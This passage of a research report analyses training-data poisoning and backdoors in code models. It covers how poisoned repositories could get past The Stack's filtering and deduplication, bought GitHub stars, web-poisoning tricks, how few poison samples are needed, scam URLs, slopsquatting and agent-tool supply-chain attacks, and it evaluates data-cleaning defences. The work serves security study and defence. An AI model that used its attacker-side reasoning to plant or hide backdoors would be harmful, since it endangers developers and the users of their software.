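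These measures would stop different payloads. A sandbox that holds only a copy of the project limits the damage from deleted files. Restricting outgoing traffic can keep leaked commands from reaching the attacker, but it may not block the remote-control payload, which waits for the attacker to connect. Stopping that payload also requires blocking incoming connections. Human approval could stop all three, provided the user reads each command before approving it. Syros and colleagues excluded sessions with human intervention, so their study doesn't show how often a user would catch the extra command.

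## Could an attacker get poisoned code into a training set?

An attacker who publishes a poisoned model chooses its training data, but one who can only publish code has to get that code through another organisation's selection process. Most companies keep that process private, so the best evidence comes from open datasets, above all The Stack, a series of code collections built largely from GitHub. Its creators trained the StarCoder models on it, and according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, Nvidia and JetBrains have also used it. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) documents how the second version was built, step by step. Most of the steps are standard practice, judging by the summary in *UltraData-Code* (2026).

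### From repository to corpus

Suppose an attacker publishes a Python repository with an insecure call in some of its files. Lozhkov and colleagues started from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, and extracted the latest archived version of the main branch of every GitHub repository. They set no minimum number of stars, which GitHub users give to repositories they like. The attacker's files would be candidates for the training set once the archive had crawled them. Getting the same files into someone else's project would be harder, because a maintainer would have to merge them into the main branch.

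The licence filter dropped commercial code and copyleft code, whose licences require derived works to stay open. It kept files with a permissive licence or none. Attackers can pass this filter by choosing a permissive licence or none for their code. Simple rules then removed generated files, data files and files with very long lines or long stretches of encoded text. These rules might catch a payload packed into one large encoded block, but they would keep a normal function with a weak encryption setting.

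The removal of near-duplicates is a much bigger obstacle. Public code is full of copies. One Python collection, CodeParrot, lost nearly 70% of its raw data in processing, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*. Lozhkov and colleagues split each file into overlapping sequences of five tokens and estimated how many sequences two files had in common. If A and B are the two sets of sequences, the measure is

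J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They treated files with a value of about 0.7 or more as duplicates. They kept one file from each group, preferring files from repositories with more stars and forks (copies of a repository under another account).

This rule would disrupt several published attacks. Schuster and colleagues made their poisoned files by inserting a few lines into ordinary ones, so the rule would usually keep the original, which came from a popular repository, and remove the poisoned copy. TROJANPUZZLE needs sixteen copies of a file that differ only in one word, which appears in two places. Changing the word in both places affects at most ten five-token sequences, so the copies of any file longer than about 60 tokens would count as duplicates. Only one would remain, and the model could not learn the substitution from it. The attacker would have to write files that differ much more,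 which takes extra work but is possible with a language model.

If copies of a file come from equally popular repositories, The Stack v2 keeps the one with the latest commit, which favours an attacker who has just uploaded one. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* instead ranks copies by stars, then forks, then whether the licence is permissive, and breaks any remaining tie in favour of the oldest repository.

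Redacting personal information to protect privacy could also interfere with some triggers. Lozhkov and colleagues used a model to redact names, email addresses and usernames from source code. This would remove the developer's identifying details from an author line, which was the best way to recognise one of Schuster and colleagues' targets, but it would not affect an import line.

The malware scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. It compared files with signatures of known malicious programs, so it would miss an outdated protocol version or a missing input check. The scan also left out the documentation and the Stack Overflow answers in the training data. A scanner had flagged 654 files in the first version of The Stack, and *StarCoder* (2023) warns that undetected malicious code may remain.

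### Quality filters and sampling

Other developers select more strictly. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports a minimum of ten stars for repositories the team crawled itself, followed by a model-based filter that removes low-quality or uninformative files. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a similar star threshold for pull requests, bug reports and commits. For plain code, its developers loosened their quality filter because the strict version discarded too much. Such quality filters can remove carelessly made poison, but they can still let through an insecure function that is tidy and well documented.

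Some pipelines also test whether code works. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes checking the syntax of files and running selected ones. Running the code could remove some of Schuster and colleagues' poisoned files, which did not have to work, but it could not remove a working program with a vulnerability.

*Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) describes a dataset that excludes pull requests nobody approved or merged. This rule and the dataset's other filters reduced 16.4 million pull requests to 6.0 million. The rule keeps out poisoned code that a project's maintainers reject, but an attacker can merge pull requests into their own repository.

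A file that passes every filter may still be left out of training. Lozhkov and colleagues cut the Java code from about 480 gigabytes to 200, so a Java file had roughly a 42% chance of staying if they chose at random, but they did not cut Python this way. *OctoLong* (2026) describes a training mix with only 61,111 samples taken directly from The Stack v2, so few that they would probably miss any particular repository.

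An attacker benefits when a model trains on the same data more than once. Lozhkov and colleagues allowed up to five passes over their data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes three passes over selected repository code. It also describes synthetic material that another model derived from such code, including reviews, rewritten versions and translations into other programming languages. Rewriting could repair a vulnerability or spread it to several new files.

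Old datasets also stay in use. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists a code collection that reflects removal requests only up to February 2023. Nobody can add poisoned code to that collection now, but any planted before then is still there. BigCode's *The Stack* describes a later release that omits the repositories of users who have left GitHub, but developers who use an earlier copy still train on that code.

### Stars for sale

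Developers once trained code models mainly on popular repositories, so an attacker had to make a repository look popular. Schuster and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 600 stars were enough to put a repository among the top 5,000 in Python. They noted that one person can star a repository from many accounts and that several services sold stars. An attacker needs far fewer stars if the training set's threshold is ten, or if it has no threshold.

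He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) measured this trade in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*. Their tool searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within 30 days of each other. It found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. After discarding repositories where fake stars were only a small part of the total, the researchers counted 18,617 that had probably run a fake-star campaign.

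The trade in GitHub stars surged in 2024. That July, 16.66% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign of bought stars. The tool can't prove that anyone bought a particular star. But GitHub had deleted about 90% of the flagged repositories by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample, which suggests that most of the suspicions were justified.

The usual minimum order of 50 stars would easily clear a ten-star threshold. Getting a near-duplicate chosen over the original could cost much more, since the attacker's repository would need more stars. Most of the flagged repositories were also poorly suited to poisoning, because 84% were active for less than ten days and a crawler might never have visited them.

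He and colleagues infer that most of these repositories advertised malware to people, disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. They report no case of someone buying stars to get code into a training set. An attacker trying to do that would have good reason to keep an inconspicuous, useful-looking repository online for years, and GitHub would have less reason to delete it.

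### Pages that change before the download

Code models also learn from web pages. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to tamper with those pages.

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. If a listed site's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and put up different content. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version, although the dataset's creators saw a harmless page. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

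Their other attack, frontrunning, works on sites the attacker doesn't control. Wikipedia's official snapshots go through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before the snapshot reaches it. An editor may undo the change soon afterwards, but it stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset.

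Split-view poisoning does not transfer well to The Stack. The Stack's second version identifies each file by a fingerprint of its contents, so a file changed later would no longer match, and the third version includes the contents themselves. An attacker who owns a repository does not need frontrunning, because they can leave the poisoned file there until the next crawl. Both attacks are more relevant to the documentation and tutorials that model developers add to the code in their training sets.

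### A percentage or a number

Studies of code models usually report the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, such as the 0.2% of 80,000 files in the covert attacks on CodeGen. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, the number of poisoned files needed grows with the corpus, and almost no attacker could supply enough for a large one.

| Training set | 0.2% of the files | 250 files as a share |
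|---|---|---|
| 80,000 files | 160 | 0.31% |
| 1 million files | 2,000 | 0.025% |
| 1 billion files | 2 million | 0.000025% |

The right-hand column matters because of an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 general language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more data, about 20 tokens per parameter in the standard setting, and the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

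The payload was gibberish, so each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard each token is to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size.

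For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training tokens. That model saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack was no weaker. Souly and colleagues also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, using poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

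None of these payloads was insecure code. Gibberish is an easy payload because it doesn't have to fit the prompt, whereas a vulnerability has to fit the surrounding function and leave the program working. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. Their largest training set held 260 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the size of Mellum2's training corpus.

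The trigger may matter even more than the payload. In the gibberish experiment, clean documents presumably almost never contained the trigger, so adding more of them did not teach the model a different response to it. A trigger that programmers write themselves also appears in clean files. If the attacker wants ECB wherever someone chooses an encryption mode, every clean file with CBC is evidence against the payload, and a larger corpus contains more such files. The number of poisoned files would then have to grow with the corpus. Souly and colleagues did not test this case, which matters most to an attacker who can't type the victim's prompt.

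The closest evidence on code is mixed. Wang and colleagues' 20 poisoned functions became much less effective in a larger dataset, even though their dead-code triggers were also rare. Twenty may be close to the minimum, where a little dilution can determine whether the attack works. Near that minimum, the number that works in one dataset would be a poor guide to the number needed in a larger one.

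It is also uncertain how long such a backdoor lasts. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They did not train their pre-trained models further to become assistants, but they cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which a gibberish backdoor survived such training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

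### Scam addresses in generated code

In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency tokens on pump.fun, a trading platform. After several rounds of fixing errors with ChatGPT's help, he ran the script, which sent his wallet's private key to a web address that belonged to scammers. Within 30 minutes, he had lost about $2,500.

Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) tested in *Scam2Prompt* whether this was an isolated accident. They took known scam addresses from two public databases and found 28,570 pages that still worked. Language models read each page and wrote programming requests that its content might answer. Four models then wrote code for these requests without searching the web, and three detection services checked every address in the code. The researchers counted a program as malicious if at least one service flagged an address in it.

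Across more than 265,000 requests, an average of 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The average for each pairing of request writer and code writer ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%. Every request came from a scam page, so these rates don't apply to ordinary programmers.

The researchers also gave seven models released in 2025 a set of 1,377 requests that had led all four earlier models to produce malicious addresses. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, writing malicious programs for 12.9% of the requests, and DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 did worst, at 47.3%. Gemini's figure is low largely because it refused 40% of the requests; 22.3% of the programs it did write were malicious. A scam address appeared in the text of 342 requests, but excluding them barely changes the range (13.8% to 48.8%). Chen and colleagues describe this as a stress test because they chose requests that had already produced bad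 outcomes.

General safety filters hardly helped. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 3,452 malicious programs the researchers gave it, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.43%. Checking each address against a list of known scams before showing the code would work better, at least for scams already on the list.

The study is strong evidence that scam material from the web has reached production models. However, it doesn't trace individual addresses to training documents, and a model can also invent a plausible address that a scammer happens to have registered. The study also isn't evidence of a backdoor, because the addresses appeared in answer to normal requests, with no planted trigger. Most of the scammers were probably trying to fool people. In the pump.fun case, they had posted documentation for their service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites, where both people and crawlers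 would find it.

### Contaminating a model and controlling it

One reading of this evidence is that poisoning takes little effort. Anyone can publish a repository, an open dataset may include it even if it has no stars, and one person can produce 250 documents. Fraudsters appear to have contaminated several companies' models without knowing how those companies train them.

A precise backdoor arguably needs much more than getting poisoned code into the training set. Enough of the attacker's examples have to survive duplicate removal and sampling with the trigger and payload intact, and specialised poison filters may also remove some of them. The remaining examples have to outweigh clean examples of the same decision, and their effect has to last through later training. Published attacks on code models mostly avoid these losses because the researchers put the poisoned files directly into the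 training set.

Both readings are plausible, but for different payloads. Pump.fun offered no official interface for trading programs, so there was little legitimate material to offset the scammers' documentation. An attacker would have a similar opportunity with an obscure library or a new service. Making a model choose ECB for one company and CBC for everyone else is far harder, because the corpus already contains so many examples of that choice.

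The attacker also gets little feedback. The Stack has a public tool that lets developers check whether their repositories are included, and an attacker can use it too. But if a company keeps its training data secret, the attacker has to wait for the finished model and test it, possibly months later. If the backdoor doesn't work, the attacker can't easily tell whether a filter removed the files or the model was trained on them but didn't learn the backdoor.

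## Which weaknesses are planted, and whether they reach shipped software

Published attacks have planted payloads ranging from a single weak encryption setting to code that steals data. The table groups the main payload types under the closest CWE numbers. Its entries apply to code that the attacker has not disguised.

| Payload | Could it be an honest mistake? | What the attacker can do with it | What is likely to catch it |
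|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption or password settings (CWE-327, CWE-916) | Yes, often one wrong word or number | Read data or guess passwords, after getting hold of the protected copies | A scanner rule, or a reviewer who knows cryptography |
| Certificate check switched off (CWE-295) | Yes, programmers do this while testing | Read or alter traffic, from a position between the two computers | A scanner rule |
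| SQL or command injection (CWE-89, CWE-78) | Yes | Steal data or take over a server, often through a web form | Scanners that follow data, and tests with hostile input |
| Unsafe page templates, leading to cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Yes | Run a script in another visitor's browser | The same, though less reliably |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Yes | Read private files over the network | Tests with hostile file names |
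| Network service open to every address (CWE-1327) | Yes, many tutorials do this | Depends on the service and on any firewall | A scan of the running system |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | Yes, often one function call | Run commands, if the program loads a file the attacker supplies | A scanner rule for the call |
| Memory errors (CWE-787, CWE-416) | Yes, in C and C++ | Anything from a crash to full control, with considerable skill | Automated tests with random input |
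| Malicious package or web address (CWE-829) | Only if the name sounds right | Run code or steal secrets on first use | Lists of known threats, and a look at who owns the name |
| Openly malicious code (CWE-506) | No | Act as soon as the program runs | Reading the code |

Most published attacks target Python, which manages memory automatically, so they rarely plant memory errors. Memory errors would be an obvious choice for an attack on a C project.

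An attacker who plants an ordinary-looking flaw has to find the programs that ship with it. The attacker has no list of those programs if the model recommends ECB encryption to everyone, but at least knows where to look if the trigger is tied to one company. A malicious address or an openly malicious script works at once, but it has no innocent explanation and may lead investigators to its owner.

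### Flaws that models write anyway

Unpoisoned models also make most of the mistakes in the table, so finding one gives a programmer little reason to suspect sabotage. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often current coding agents make such mistakes. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities, they removed the surrounding function, the whole file or a larger part of the project, which gave 450 tasks. The agents had to rebuild the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

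The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but their code both worked and resisted the attack for only 16.4% to 25.1%. For GPT-5.6 Sol the two figures were 89.1% and 24.7%, so about 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

That rate doesn't apply to ordinary code, because every task covers a place where a programmer had already made a security mistake, and the researchers favoured difficult cases from large projects. The strongest models do much better on other tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that closed models wrote working and secure code for 73% to 75% of the short functions in CWEval and 56% to 59% of the web applications in BaxBench.

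Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the share of tasks that produced a vulnerability at 44%, almost unchanged from its first edition. The company sells security testing, so it benefits from alarming figures. The report gives an overall pass rate of 56%, but 51% for specialised coding models and 52% for general-purpose ones, so the overall figure must cover a different set of models. According to The Next Web (2026), the prompts again did not ask for secure code.

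In Veracode's tests, models wrote secure code for 87% of the cryptography tasks and 83% of those on SQL injection, but for only 15% of those on cross-site scripting and 12% of those on log injection, where an outsider can write false entries into a program's records. How easily a planted weakness could be mistaken for an accidental one therefore depends heavily on which weakness it is.

Suppose a trigger appears in 1% of the prompts where a weakness could occur, and the model produces the payload 90% of the time when it does. If the payload is weak cryptography, the overall rate of that flaw rises from 13% to about 13.8%. A tester comparing the poisoned model with a clean one would need roughly 30,000 such prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the payload is cross-site scripting, the rate rises only from 85% to 85.05%, and the tester would need about 8 million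 prompts per model.

An attacker gains little by training a model to write a flaw that it already writes 85% of the time. Poisoning increases flaws most where models normally write secure code, but a tester who guesses the trigger can easily expose the backdoor in those cases. Ten encryption prompts with the trigger and ten without would probably be enough.

Asking for secure code removes some accidental flaws. Wu and colleagues added to every task a sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of working and secure solutions rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three of the four models they retested, and by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Poison with Style*, a similar request made almost no difference to the backdoor. A flaw that survives the request is therefore only slightly more suspicious, since most solutions in Wu and colleagues' test were still insecure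 or broken with it.

### Whether programmers accept the flaw

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee et al., 2023) tested poisoned assistants on professional developers who had not been told about the poisoning. The researchers used TROJANPUZZLE to poison a CodeGen model with about 6 billion parameters and built it into a common editor. Ten developers could request code in plain English, ten got suggestions as they typed, and ten had no assistant, but all 30 could search the web. The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch records from a database and look up an internet address with a system command.

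In the table, the number before the slash is how many developers in each group had the flaw in their code, and the number after it is how many got the flaw from the poisoned suggestion. One developer without an assistant did not complete the encryption task.

| Flaw | Code on request | Suggestions while typing | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 / 9 | 8 / 4 | 4 of 9 |
| ECB encryption | 8 / 8 | 3 / 3 | 1 of 9 |
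| SQL injection | 9 / 9 | 8 / 3 | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 / 7 | 5 / 3 | 2 of 10 |

The poisoned assistant that wrote code on request did the most damage with ECB and command injection. It made no visible difference with SQL injection, because nine of the ten developers without an assistant made the same mistake.

Developers who got suggestions while typing often began by copying an example from the web, so the assistant had less chance to influence them. It could still influence them later. One security specialist who had chosen CBC accepted ECB from the assistant without question while fixing an unrelated error.

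Security specialists did not do better overall. None of the eight who had an assistant used a safe encryption key, compared with two of the other twelve. But most of the specialists were unfamiliar with cryptographic practice, and two of the four who could request code avoided command injection. The groups are too small to conclude that expertise doesn't help.

Unlike Yan and colleagues' smaller study, this one included no clean assistant, so it is better evidence of whether people accept flawed code than of the effect of poisoning. The tasks were also unrelated to the developers' jobs, and several developers said they had concentrated on getting the code to work in the time available.

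An earlier experiment gives some idea of what a clean assistant does. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, compared 33 people who could use OpenAI's Codex model with 14 who could not. Most were students. The share of secure answers was lower with the assistant on four of five tasks:

- For encryption, it was 21% with the assistant and 43% without.
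- For signing a message, it was 3% and 21%.
- For restricting access to one folder, it was 12% and 29%.
- For adding a database record, it was 36% and 50%.

The results for the remaining task, in C, were mixed. The evidence is weaker than the abstract's claim that code written with the assistant was significantly less secure. Some differences on single tasks were significant in simple comparisons. In the analysis that adjusted for experience and security training, none remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the result for all tasks together narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with an assistant made only 10% more security mistakes than those without one.

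The finding on confidence matters more for poisoning. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. On the folder task, participants who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code (average ratings of 4.0 and 1.5). Perry and colleagues also found that 87% of the secure answers needed substantial changes to the assistant's output. A programmer who trusts the assistant is less likely to make such changes.

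Both studies used models that are now very old. Current assistants write better code, which may give people more reason to trust them and less practice at catching mistakes, but neither study can test that.

### From review to release

After a programmer accepts the code, it usually has to pass tests, a scanner and perhaps a reviewer. Suppose a poisoned model produces the payload for 90% of triggered requests, programmers accept 80% of those payloads, the scanner misses a quarter of those, and reviewers miss half of what gets past the scanner. About 9% of triggered requests would put a flaw into the released program (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5). The real chance could be much higher, because these checks are not independent. An attacker chooses a payload that the scanner misses, and a reviewer who sees a clean scan may look less closely.

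Functional tests rarely catch these weaknesses. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports files. It wrote 33 checks and corrected a fault they revealed. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it let an uploaded file choose which kinds of object to create. Normal use would not have revealed this flaw.

Human reviewers also have more code to read. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily. They write that developers review a shrinking share of the changes, but their experiments test only agents as reviewers. When they asked agents to check vulnerable code those agents had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. This is encouraging,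 although it doesn't show how many false alarms the agents would raise on secure code.

A team that suspects a model has a backdoor shouldn't rely on it to review its own work. A model from another developer would be a better reviewer, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest it would also catch more accidental weaknesses. Their best agent solved 113 of the 450 tasks securely, but 198 were solved securely by at least one of the six agents. None of the six solved the other 252 securely.

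### How one flaw becomes many

A flaw in a released library also affects the programs that use it, and they remain affected until their owners update to a corrected version. Agents can also spread a flaw within a project. Sun and colleagues gave agents the same tasks in two versions of a project, one where the code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it contained a similar vulnerability.

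In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure answers from agents including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. When asked why they had written a vulnerable passage, the agents pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. The comparison between the two versions of the tasks shows that the existing code affected the output, which the agents' explanations alone would not prove.

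The effect was much smaller when the agents added a new web application to a project that already held other, independent ones. Across 96 such tasks, existing insecure applications lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no existing applications. The 35.4-point figure, by contrast, combines the harm from an insecure example with the benefit of a secure one. Telling the agents to be careful reduced the copying but did not stop it.

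Sun and colleagues did not study sabotage, but their results imply that once a programmer accepts a planted flaw, an unpoisoned agent may copy it into new code without any trigger. Replacing the poisoned model would not stop this, so developers would also have to find and correct the original flaw.

The released code may later become training data. Wu and colleagues' security experts audited 20 failures per model and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. A model could reproduce a planted flaw from a popular project in the same way. It would usually do so with or without the trigger, because it would learn to link the two only if the published files also contained the trigger. Those files could contain a company's licence notice, but not a phrase that somebody typed into a chat.

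### Packages that do not exist

Attackers can also get malicious code into software through slopsquatting, which means registering package names that models invent. Developers install packages by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and models sometimes recommend a plausible name that doesn't belong to any real package. An attacker can register that name and publish malicious code under it, so that developers who follow the model's advice install the code. This requires no access to the model or its training data.

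Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a large 2024 study with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. He collected 199,840 answers to programming questions and checked the package names in them against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names mentioned were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of the answers contained at least one invented name. In the 2024 study, invented names averaged 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new test, was 4.8%.

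All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Registry rules prevent outsiders from registering some of these names. The models invented names at a higher rate when answering questions written by a language model than when answering questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow.

Attackers have been slow to use this opportunity. An early version of Churilov's list was accidentally public for six months. In that time, people registered only about 1% of the invented names, and the rate was no higher for names on the list than for names he never published. The danger is still real, because at least 23 names that the models suggested once belonged to malicious packages, and someone published malware under another after his test.

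Checking that a package exists is not enough protection. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small local models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov's rates exclude such packages because he counted a name as invented only if nobody had registered it when the model produced it.

An invented package name can also spread from one AI system to another. Aikido, a security company, describes an npm package name that appeared in a batch of 47 instruction files that a language model had written for coding agents. The name combined those of two real packages. Agents were already trying to run the package when one of the company's researchers claimed the name in January 2026, and an attacker could have claimed it first.

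### What has happened outside the laboratory

In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported the closest thing to a backdoor in a widely used model. It said that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when the prompt contained politically sensitive terms. These terms resemble a trigger because they have no bearing on how to write a program.

The cause is disputed. Someone could have deliberately trained the model to do this, or it could be a side effect of training it to treat certain political subjects differently. Natural backdoors and emergent misalignment are precedents for such an accident. A general decline in security fits an accident at least as well as sabotage, because a saboteur would normally want a particular flaw they could exploit. The model's output can't settle the question without evidence about its training.

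Confirmed attacks have targeted the software around the models. In June 2026 the Miasma worm, malicious software that spreads from project to project, reached one of Microsoft's public repositories. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, describes how an attacker used a contributor's compromised account to add five files without changing any of the program's code. Four were settings files for the coding tools Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. Opening the project in one of these tools could run the fifth, which collected passwords and access keys.

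GitHub then disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within two minutes, which broke the release process of every project that relied on one of them. Kurmi documents the malicious change in only one of the 73, so the number measures the disruption, not how far the infection spread. His account appeared on the blog of StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks.

On 29 October 2026, an attacker replaced the Claude Code extension in a marketplace run by the code-editor company Cursor. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports that the altered version was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. It started without any action by the user and tried to give the attacker remote access to the user's computer. Cursor says that on most Mac and Windows machines the extension lacked permission to turn on the remote-login service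 it needed. Phorion, the company that discovered the altered extension, says it was on Open VSX, another marketplace, but a researcher at Manifold Security disputes that the Open VSX version was compromised.

The "backdoor" in that headline is a conventional one. Neither attack changed a model's weights or training data, and a clean model would not have protected the victims. Both gave the attacker quick access to developers' machines, without the long wait and uncertain result of poisoning a training set.

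Nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate training-time backdoor in a deployed code model, as Semgrep acknowledged for open-source models in July 2026. The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare. An openly malicious payload in a popular model would probably have been discovered by now. A backdoor that occasionally makes a model write a weak encryption setting for one company might not have been, because whoever found the flaw would most likely fix it as an ordinary bug.

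## Cleaning the training data

A developer who removes the poisoned files before training does not have to find the backdoor afterwards. According to the review by Chen and colleagues, defences for code models often involve searching the training data for outliers, deleting them and retraining the model. Only somebody who controls the training can do this. The US programme that Reese and colleagues describe excluded the search for poisoned data because many organisations get their models from others and cannot see the original data.

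### Scanning files and stripping comments

The simplest way to look for the payload is to run static analysis on the training files. A false alarm does little harm, because a file with an accidental vulnerability is also a bad example to learn from. But scanners miss disguised payloads and those in comments, and they find nothing when the poisoned functions are harmless, as in BADCODE.

A language model can check whether an answer fits its request, as GPT-3.5 did in Hossen and colleagues' study, but this is likely to miss insecure answers that do fit. Checking all the training data would also take a lot of computation, since reading a text takes roughly a third as much as training a model of the same size on it. A developer would probably use a much smaller model as the filter or check only the fine-tuning data.

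Stripping comments would stop COVERT, TROJANPUZZLE and triggers in licence notices, but not triggers in imports, variable names, dead code or formatting. It would also remove useful explanations. A narrower filter could delete only comments that contain code, though it would remove some genuine usage examples.

### Outliers inside a model

For both spectral signatures and activation clustering, the developer first trains a model on the suspect data and then records its representation of each example, a list of numbers from one of the model's inner layers. Poisoned examples share a trigger and a payload, so their representations should resemble each other and differ from the rest.

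For spectral signatures, let hᵢ be the representation of example i and μ the average over all examples. The developer subtracts μ from every representation, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix, and calculates its top singular vector v. This is the direction, with length 1, in which the examples vary most. The score is

sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

The developer deletes the examples with the highest scores. This works only if the poisoned examples largely determine the direction v. If the trigger moves a representation by a distance Δ in one direction, and a share ε of the examples contains the trigger, it adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. At a poison rate of 5%, that is 0.0475Δ². With 20 poisoned examples among 300,000, it is about 0.00007Δ², roughly 700 times less. In that case, v may reflect an ordinary difference, such as that between long and short functions. This could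 explain why the method found none of the 20 poisoned functions in Wang and colleagues' test.

Activation clustering sorts training examples into two groups by the similarity of their representations and flags a group if it is suspiciously small. When few examples are poisoned, the method may split the clean examples instead, and the developer then discards one part of them. Wang and colleagues cite a test on code summaries in which the method caught less than 1.24% of the examples with dead-code triggers when 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

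### Words that make code less natural

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, look for the trigger in the text of the code. Programmers write repetitive code, so even a simple model can predict much of it, and an inserted trigger breaks the pattern. Their tool, KillBadCode, uses a model that predicts each token from the three before it by counting sequences in clean code, for which about 2,000 snippets are enough. The tool deletes one token at a time and checks whether this lowers the perplexity of the remaining code.

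Suppose an attacker adds "_apple" to variable names, as in this line:

```python
result_apple = price + tax_levy
```

The perplexities in the table are invented.

| Token removed | Perplexity of what remains | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | |
| `=` | 90 | +50 |
| `_apple` | 25 | −15 |
| `_levy` | 22 | −18 |

Removing the equals sign makes the line less natural, so the tool ignores that token. Judged by this line alone, the harmless "_levy" looks more suspicious than the trigger. KillBadCode therefore adds up each token's reductions over the whole dataset. If "_apple" occurs in 100 of 10,000 files and "_levy" in four, with the same reductions each time, their totals are 1,500 and 72. The tool picks the ten tokens with the highest totals and deletes every file that contains one of them. (The actual calculation uses the logarithm of perplexity.)

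The researchers poisoned 1% of the training examples and tried five kinds of trigger on four tasks. The table gives the average share of poisoned examples that each method flagged, followed by the share of clean examples it flagged.

| Task | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 26% / 13% | 27% / 26% | 100% / 10% |
| Clone detection | 1% / 3% | 23% / 34% | 100% / 9% |
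| Code search | 7% / 9% | 17% / 27% | 100% / 6% |
| Code repair | 1% / 3% | 55% / 31% | 100% / 2% |

In five of the eight comparisons, the two older methods flagged a smaller share of the poisoned examples than of the clean ones, so deleting examples at random would have worked better. Spectral signatures did much better in the AFRAIDOOR study, which poisoned 5% of the data. But Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work that poisoned only 1% of the data, where over 90% of the flagged examples were poisoned. The method's success evidently depends heavily on the task and on the model that supplies the representations.

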